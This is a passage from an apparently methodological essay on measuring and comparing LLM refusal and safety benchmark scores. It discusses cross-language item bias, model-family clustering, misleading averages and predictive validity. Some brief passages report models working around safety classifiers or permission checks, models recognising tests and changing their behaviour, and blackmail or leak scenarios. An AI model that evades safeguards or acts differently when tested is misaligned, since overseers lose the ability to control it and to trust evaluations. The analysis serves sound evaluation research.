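The parameter τ represents DIF. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so a configuration with α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, for example, gives a safe reply with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If Swahili has γ = 0.3 and the configuration has δ = −0.2 there, the probability falls to σ(1.5) = 0.82 for a typical prompt (τ = 0) and to σ(0.8) = 0.69 for a prompt with τ = 0.7.

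The researchers first tried to find anchors by *purification*, which removes items with DIF, estimates the scale again and repeats. This eliminated every prompt, because a prompt could be free of DIF in eight languages but show it in a ninth. They then excluded prompts that almost always or almost never got a safe reply, and measured how much each remaining prompt's difficulty and discrimination differed between English and the other languages. The 40 prompts with the smallest average difference became the anchors. The researchers assumed that τ is close to zero for these prompts but didn't force it to be exactly zero.

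They tested this method on simulated data in which half of the prompts had DIF. When the effects were as often positive as negative, 4 per cent of the chosen anchors had DIF. When every affected prompt was harder outside English, 60 per cent did, which is worse than choosing at random. The method therefore depends on a similar assumption to the median rule. In the real data, the anchors had less DIF than the other prompts but were not free of it. A separate regression test found that the effect of language varied with the trait in three of the nine other languages for the average anchor, and in 5.6 for the average other prompt.

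Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, although earlier studies had led the researchers to expect the worst results in languages with little training data. The 22 consisted of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0 per cent of prompts in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Comparing Grok and GPT in English alone would therefore exaggerate the difference between them in some other languages.

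With only one configuration for each of the 16 models, 6 models were least safe in English. The pattern also held with each of the other nine languages as the reference, where the count was between 19 and 22, and on XSafety, where it was 22 of 53.

The separate estimates of γ and δ are less secure. If γ for Swahili and every configuration's δ for Swahili all rose by 0.5, the probabilities would stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the data whether Swahili prompts are harder or the models are generally less safe in Swahili, and the anchors don't help, because they only constrain τ. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) makes a similar objection to ordinary DIF tests between languages. These tests require models of equal ability in each language, but equal ability is ill-defined when the language itself affects performance. The paper instead checks whether items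 keep the same order of difficulty and discrimination in every language. Differences between models are safer to interpret, because adding the same amount to every δ for Swahili doesn't change the difference between Grok's and Claude's.

Including the prompt-specific term, τ, raised the AUC on randomly held-out replies from 0.888 to 0.940. Some of the largest values come from translation errors, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". Others may come from cultural differences. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. However, the list of problem prompts depends on the reference language. For a typical pair of reference languages, the two lists of the 100 highest values shared about 55 prompts.

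### Few models, many relatives

Comparing developers is harder than comparing languages because each developer has its own models, and often only a handful of them. Stewart and colleagues considered estimating item parameters separately for OpenAI and Anthropic, but used simpler tests because they could not establish that OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11 were enough. *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems*, a 2026 paper by their colleague Preston Botter, sets out eight open problems. Stewart and colleagues cite it on the difficulty of estimating items, choosing anchors and stating uncertainty when groups of models are small and related, and they acknowledge that simpler tests have the same problems.

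Related models such as GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano may share quirks, so a small group that includes them provides even less information than the same number of unrelated models. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of models in each related set and ρ is the correlation within a set. If OpenAI's 21 models formed seven sets of three, and responses within a set correlated at 0.5 after matching, the design effect would be 2. The 21 models would then provide about as much information as 10 or 11 unrelated ones.

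The simulations behind the family-wise cutoff did not account for this, since they generated each model's responses independently once its position on the trait was fixed. The real cutoff should probably be higher, and some of the 13 flags might not meet it. Treating each model as its own cluster does not solve the problem either. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) warn in *GYROval*, a study of cultural values in language models, that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give 5 per cent false alarms give 8 to 12 per cent.

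One remedy is to include relatedness in the statistical model, as *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does for capability benchmarks by adding a random effect for each model family. Another is to check whether the results depend on one developer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports such a check on 122 models and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Item difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable when each developer's models were left out in turn. Refusal items may be less stable, because developers disagree more about what their models should refuse than about which exam answers are correct.

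With thousands of models, researchers can also select fair items using one set of models and test those items on another. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* did this for five capability benchmarks and five model families, including Llama and Qwen. The researchers split the accounts that had published the models into two halves, which kept each account's models together. They used the models from one half to find the items with the least DIF between families, then used those items to rank the models from the other half.

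The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full benchmarks and the low-DIF versions, but close comparisons were much less stable. Among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47 per cent changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11 to 25 per cent for random subsets of the same length. The fifth benchmark showed no more reversals than random subsets did, and no family consistently gained or lost. Nobody has refusal scores for enough models to repeat the experiment at this scale, but a one-point lead on a refusal benchmark should be treated with at least as much caution.

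### When there is only one model

An evaluator can't use a group test to check whether one new model's score is comparable with other models' scores, because a single model has no group average or loading. The evaluator could instead test the model repeatedly under different conditions and measure how much its score changes.

Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible actions and scored how often each model preferred one side. They varied the model's role and the topic, and also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at a second temperature. Scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. If refusal scores behaved this way, a model's score under one system prompt would be comparable only with other models' scores under the same prompt. To find out whether a new model was unusually sensitive to role, language or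 wording, an evaluator would need to vary these for a few established models too.

Repeating the same prompt can't replace varying its wording, because repetition doesn't remove the wording's effect on the score. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose replacing each system's single score with a profile built from repeated tests under varied conditions.

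Personas can also turn one model into a group of respondents. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer a personality questionnaire as many different people, so that loadings could be estimated separately for each model. When the personas came from demographic details, pairs of models had significantly different loadings on 16 to 22 of the 44 items, so they failed metric invariance. Refusal could be tested in the same way by giving each model a hundred system prompts. This would test whether the items correlate in the same way when a model's instructions change, but it would not show that two models with default instructions and equal scores are equally strict.

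*Person-fit statistics* offer a different check. They ask whether one test-taker's pattern of passes and failures is plausible given its total score. A common version, called outfit, is the average over items of

(x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the probability of a pass that the IRT model predicts. The expected value is 1. Suppose two models each pass five of ten prompts, of which five are easy (P = 0.9) and five are hard (P = 0.1). One passes all the easy prompts and fails all the hard ones, which gives an outfit of 0.11. The other fails two easy prompts and passes two hard ones, which gives 3.67. The models have equal scores, but the second may have trained on some of the hard prompts or misunderstood some of the easy ones, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle other requests.

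Very low values can also matter. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used a related item statistic to compare people with personas played by a language model, on a scale calibrated to people. For six of the seven items on each subscale, the personas' value was below 0.70, so their answers were more predictable than the scale allowed for. For a refusal benchmark, ten items are far too few for a stable result, and the values of P must come from a reasonably large set of other models.

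Person-fit checks also can't detect a judge that is slightly too generous to a model on every item, because the model's passes and failures will look normal for a stricter model. This is the anchor problem again, and only outside evidence, such as human labels for the model's replies, can reveal the error.

### How much equality is enough

Few real tests would satisfy Meredith's definition exactly, and many psychometricians don't require them to. Under *partial invariance*, as Wallin and Huang describe it, the analyst lets some items differ between groups and uses the rest to connect the scales. Under *approximate invariance*, the analyst assumes that every item may differ between groups, but only slightly. These approaches suit refusal benchmarks better than a search for perfect anchors, which found none on MultiJail.

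DIF on a few items can also be tolerable in practice, because it may hardly affect the total. If all 13 flagged HarmBench items favoured the same developer by 50 percentage points, its overall pass rate would change by only 1.6 points (13 × 0.5 / 398). Whether that matters depends on the comparison. It is small compared with the 27-point gap between closed and open models, but it is most of the 2.3-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Small differences on many items are a bigger problem than large differences on a few. An advantage of two points on every item would raise the total by two points, and no DIF test would detect it, because a group of models that was stricter overall would produce the same results.

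A more permissive view, which Sühr and colleagues associate with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, is that benchmarks need only rank models. Its best evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers recreated well-known test sets and found that models kept their order even though their accuracies changed. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings can be useful without measuring anything, but reply that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. Commercial language models are trained on different data, and their safety training probably differs even more than the rest of their training.

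The strict level, which requires equal error variances, is the easiest to give up. If the errors average zero in both groups, unequal variances don't bias a comparison of group averages, but they do matter when there is a pass mark. Suppose two developers' models are equally inclined to refuse and should score 85 on average, but the errors have a standard deviation of 3 for one developer and 6 for the other. With normally distributed errors and a pass mark of 90, about 5 per cent of the first developer's models would pass, and about 20 per cent of the second's.

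## What a safety evaluation may conclude from refusal scores

Stewart and colleagues note that benchmark scores already influence procurement guidelines and deployment decisions. Developers also publish such scores in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The conclusions a score can support depend first on how the developer calculated it.

### The metrics in current use

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main metric for difficult requests is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. A safe partial answer counts as a success, so the metric is not a refusal rate. For jailbreaks, OpenAI does report the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. It also plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones.

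For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" on harmful requests and "over-refusal rates" on benign ones. HELM Safety averages the scores from its five benchmarks. The table shows how a model that refused everything would score on each metric.

| Metric | Used for | Result for a model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe completion rate" | GPT-6 Astra | Close to 100% |
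| Share of jailbreaks refused | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| "Harmless response rate" | Claude Opus 5 | 100% |
| "Over-refusal rate" (lower is better) | Claude Opus 5 | 100% |
| Mean of five benchmarks | HELM Safety | Full marks on four of the five |

Comparisons between models also depend on where the prompts came from. OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixed set of jailbreaks in the system card came from attacker models that OpenAI had told to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected the past models to do worse. The effect can be large. If two models each refuse 90 per cent of all attacks and their failures are unrelated, then on a test containing only attacks that beat the first model, the first would score 0 and the second 90 per cent.

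Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But if the cybersecurity tests used prompts similar to those in its training, the 32.5-point gap overstates the difference on attacks in general.

An attacker can also try again. If a model refused each attempt with a probability of 0.915, and the attempts were independent, it would refuse all ten of ten attempts only 41 per cent of the time. OpenAI has a separate test for this, which the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help on every attempt.

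Refusal scores may also serve as evidence that a developer is meeting its legal duties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The card's summary of this framework mentions assessing and reducing systemic risk, but no minimum refusal rate.

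### What an average hides

Suppose model A refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 60 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80 per cent of the harmful requests and answers 75 per cent of the harmless ones. The average of the two rates is 77.5 per cent for both models.

Suppose models A and B each receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A answers 5 harmful requests and refuses 3,960 harmless ones. B answers 20 harmful requests and refuses 2,475 harmless ones. Choosing A therefore prevents 15 harmful answers but adds 1,485 unnecessary refusals, or 99 for each harmful answer prevented. Treating the two models as equals makes sense only if a harmful answer is exactly 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the ratio would be 999. An unweighted average thus contains a value judgement that probably nobody chose and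 that changes with the mix of requests.

Over-refusal benchmarks exaggerate how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, because they test harmless requests that look harmful. Models would seldom refuse ordinary requests about recipes or spreadsheets.

Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. An average of the two results could have risen, fallen or stayed the same, and a customer writing security software would have learned little from it.

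Averages can also shrink important differences. If HELM Safety's five benchmarks count equally, a 20-point lead on HarmBench adds only 4 points to the average. The other three benchmarks of harmful requests are too easy to widen that gap much.

### Combining scores that point in opposite directions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied what happens when an average mixes benchmarks that reward refusing (HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) with one that rewards answering (OR-Bench-Hard). The three pairwise correlations were 0.89, −0.67 and −0.77, which average −0.18. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusing scored higher, the two negative correlations became positive and the average rose to 0.78.

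For models left out of the calibration, the ranking from 25 items chosen adaptively for each model correlated with the full ranking at 0.79 for the original composite and 0.96 for the reversed one.

The reason is that opposite scores cancel. If each benchmark has a variance of 1, the average of the three has a variance of

(3 + 2 × the sum of the three correlations) / 9

This gives 0.21 before the reversal and 0.85 after it. In the original composite, the models are close together and hard to tell apart with a short test. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard also improved how well 25 randomly chosen items recover the average of all eight benchmarks, from 0.65 to 0.82. That gain was larger than the gain from any method for choosing items.

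The reversed composite is a coherent measure of strictness, but a higher score does not mean better behaviour. The table illustrates the difference with one refusal benchmark and one over-refusal benchmark.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Average of these two | Strictness (average refusal rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
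| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Strictness distinguishes A from B, but it ranks the model that refuses everything first and the model that makes no mistakes last. The ordinary average ranks those two models in the right order but can't distinguish A from B. An evaluator can report both refusal rates instead of choosing between strictness and the average.

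Another fault of the original three-benchmark average is that two of its benchmarks give higher scores for refusing. If a developer makes a model stricter and it gains 10 points on HarmBench and 10 on SORRY-Bench but loses 15 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average still rises by 1.7 points.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Stewart and colleagues divide the use of a score into data, a claim and a *warrant*, the reason for thinking the data support the claim. The same passes and failures can support a narrow claim well but provide little support for a broad one.

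| Claim | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|
| Model A refuses more of HarmBench than model B | The same settings and scorer for both, with a margin of error from repeated replies |
| A reliably refuses requests about weapons | Many new weapons prompts in varied forms, and proof that A is able to answer them |
| One developer's models are stricter than another's | Human labels for both developers' replies, and prompts that work the same way for both |
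| A is safer than B in general | Tests of other kinds of unsafe behaviour, and weights for combining the results |
| A's users will receive fewer harmful answers than B's | Tests of both complete products, and samples of real conversations after release |

Even a perfect score on one type of harm leaves considerable uncertainty. HarmBench has 56 prompts about chemical or biological harm. If a model refuses all of them, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit for its failure rate on similar prompts is still about 5 per cent. A failure rate that high might be acceptable for requests for rude jokes, but not for requests about nerve agents. The limit is also valid only if the 56 prompts are a random sample of such requests, and they are not.

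Adding more refusal prompts is not enough to support a claim of general safety, because some failures are unrelated to what the user asked for. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A benchmark of harmful requests would not detect this behaviour.

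Different kinds of safety may not improve together. Wang and colleagues put 21 models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more academic knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding these actions (correlation −0.44), but knowledge was almost unrelated to how well the models resisted jailbreaks.

### Models that are safe because they are incapable

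AgentHarm can make weak agents look safe. Wang and colleagues calculated its safety score as 1 minus the average share of the grading criteria that the agent met. The benchmark's scorer also records whether the agent refused, but the safety score doesn't use this, so an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails can still score as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked safest, answered only 30 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

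If r is the share of tasks that a model refuses and q is the average share of the criteria it meets on the others, then

score = 1 − (1 − r) × q

A hypothetical model that refuses 40 per cent of the tasks and meets 20 per cent of the criteria on the rest scores 0.88. If its successor refuses just as often but is a better agent and meets 80 per cent of the criteria on the rest, it scores 0.52. Someone who took the first score as evidence of a tendency to refuse would not expect this drop, and might wrongly blame it on the successor's safety training.

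*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, makes a similar point about GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is far more capable, but it may be judged less safe because it could produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

Evaluators can separate ability from refusal by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. During training, Anthropic produces "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and gives some outside evaluators access to models without harmlessness training. If such a version also fails a harmful task, the ordinary version's failure is not evidence that it would refuse. The evaluator should then repeat the test whenever the model gets new tools or further training, or a more capable successor is released.

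### From refusal rates to risk

The same refusal rate can imply very different amounts of harm, depending on how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues propose the estimate

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and each category's share of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their published results for violence and sexual content don't match the formula, so the last column gives recalculated values for all four.

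| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

The refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by only 13 points, but the estimated number of harmful answers differs by a factor of about 800.

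The estimate assumes that the model refuses real queries about a topic as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which were written to test refusal. Real queries may be milder or phrased differently. The formula also leaves out severity, and one reply that encourages suicide could easily matter more than a thousand explicit stories. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for them.

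Yu and colleagues' second example does estimate the harm in dollars. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6 per cent of HarmBench's copyright prompts under jailbreak attacks. They assumed that a platform receives 3.6 million queries a year, that 1 per cent of these are relevant attacks, and that 0.2 per cent of failures lead to legal action at an average cost of $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the 1 per cent covers all jailbreak-like queries, not just those about copyright. They present it only as an order of magnitude, and much of it comes from assumptions about users and courts rather than from the refusal score.

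Weighting by exposure can also change what a score measures. In a test of conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that 59 per cent of these conversations took place on ChatGPT and 3 per cent on Claude. The burden estimate could help a regulator decide which product to inspect first, but the rate of inadequate replies would be more useful to a parent choosing between the two.

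### Whether refusal scores predict behaviour in use

A test has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast some later outcome. For refusal scores, the outcome might be how often a model gives harmful help to real users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues distinguish this from their own finding that a few items can reproduce a full benchmark's score. That finding is not evidence that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

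The system cards don't contain such forecasts either. OpenAI built its difficult prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also tested the model without the surrounding safeguards.

Results on one test may not carry over to another, even when the same company runs both. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in longer conversations. Safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved its results on both tests. According to Yu and colleagues, 68 per cent of safety benchmarks use only single exchanges.

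Claude Fable 5 shows how much the safeguards around a model can affect refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards stop a query, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100 per cent on biology and cybersecurity questions.

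Testers disagreed about how to score the replacement answers. Artificial Analysis included them, while Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The problem is worse for a safety test, because if the safeguards pass a harmful request to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 refuses it, the refusal is not evidence about Fable's own tendencies. On one benchmark of long tasks, only a separate log recorded the switch, so an evaluator who read just the replies could have missed it.

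Safeguards can also change after an evaluation. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. A June measurement of the product's biology refusals would therefore have been badly out of date within two months. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the newer products are again one model with two sets of safeguards, so an evaluator still has to specify which product a score describes.

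A model may treat evaluators differently from other users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account looks high-risk. An evaluator who sends thousands of harmful prompts from one account could trigger this and measure a higher refusal rate than most users would get on the same prompts.

Models can also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The audit was not a refusal benchmark, but a model that refuses more when it suspects a test would get an inflated refusal score.

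Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every prompt, the models' estimated positions rose by a median of 1.69 units. For an item with a discrimination of 1, that would raise an 80 per cent probability of refusal to 96 per cent. A person-fit check caught only 35 per cent of these cases, because a uniformly cautious model looks just like a strict one. Comparing each model with its own earlier score caught 84 per cent, but this comparison isn't possible for a new model.

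A developer could directly test whether refusal scores predict a model's behavior after release by recording each model's scores beforehand, then applying the same scorer to a random sample of real conversations. It should compare the earlier scores with the share of harmful requests that received harmful help, since the total number of harmful responses also depends on who uses the product. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch, so it may already have much of the data this test needs.

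### The case for a single number

Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is sometimes enough. A company choosing among thirty chatbots needs a shortlist, and few purchasing departments have time to weigh a dozen safety results for each. A fixed formula also stops vendors from advertising whichever metric makes their own model look best. In a weighted sum, evaluators can give more weight to the harms they think matter most, without assuming that the harms share a cause.

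These are good arguments for an index whose weights were chosen for a purpose and published, but not for an unweighted mean of whatever benchmarks are available. Model A leads model B by 83.3 to 78.3 if refusals of harmful requests count twice, but B leads by 76.7 to 71.7 if answers to harmless requests count twice. When a modest change in weights reverses the order, buyers need to see the component scores.

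The index should also have minimum scores, so that a good result on one harm can't offset a dangerous one on another. A school could require very high scores on self-harm and sexual content and still get a single ranking of the models that pass, based on how few harmless questions they refuse.

### A reporting template

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed were explicit about the risks they left out. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting every safety score with what it measures, how it was calculated and which models were tested. The template below adds the other information discussed above and is filled in with invented entries for one narrow claim.

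| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model X refuses phishing requests more often than model Y |
| Systems tested | Dated versions of X and Y, with no system prompt and no external filters |
| Prompts | 300 new phishing requests and 300 harmless lookalikes, all in English |
| Sampling | Ten replies per prompt |
| Scoring | One LLM judge, with human labels for 200 replies from each model |
| Harmful requests (X, Y) | Refused: 88%, 79%. Safe partial answer: 6%, 8%. Harmful help: 4%, 10%. Unusable reply: 2%, 3% |
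| Harmless requests (X, Y) | Answered: 91%, 93% |
| Margin of error | 3 points on each difference, from resampling prompts |
| Ability | Versions of X and Y without refusal training complete 85% and 83% of the phishing tasks |
| Comparability | A second judge gives the same order, and the first judge's error rates are similar for X and Y |
| Not tested | Other harms, other languages, long conversations, repeated attacks and real traffic |
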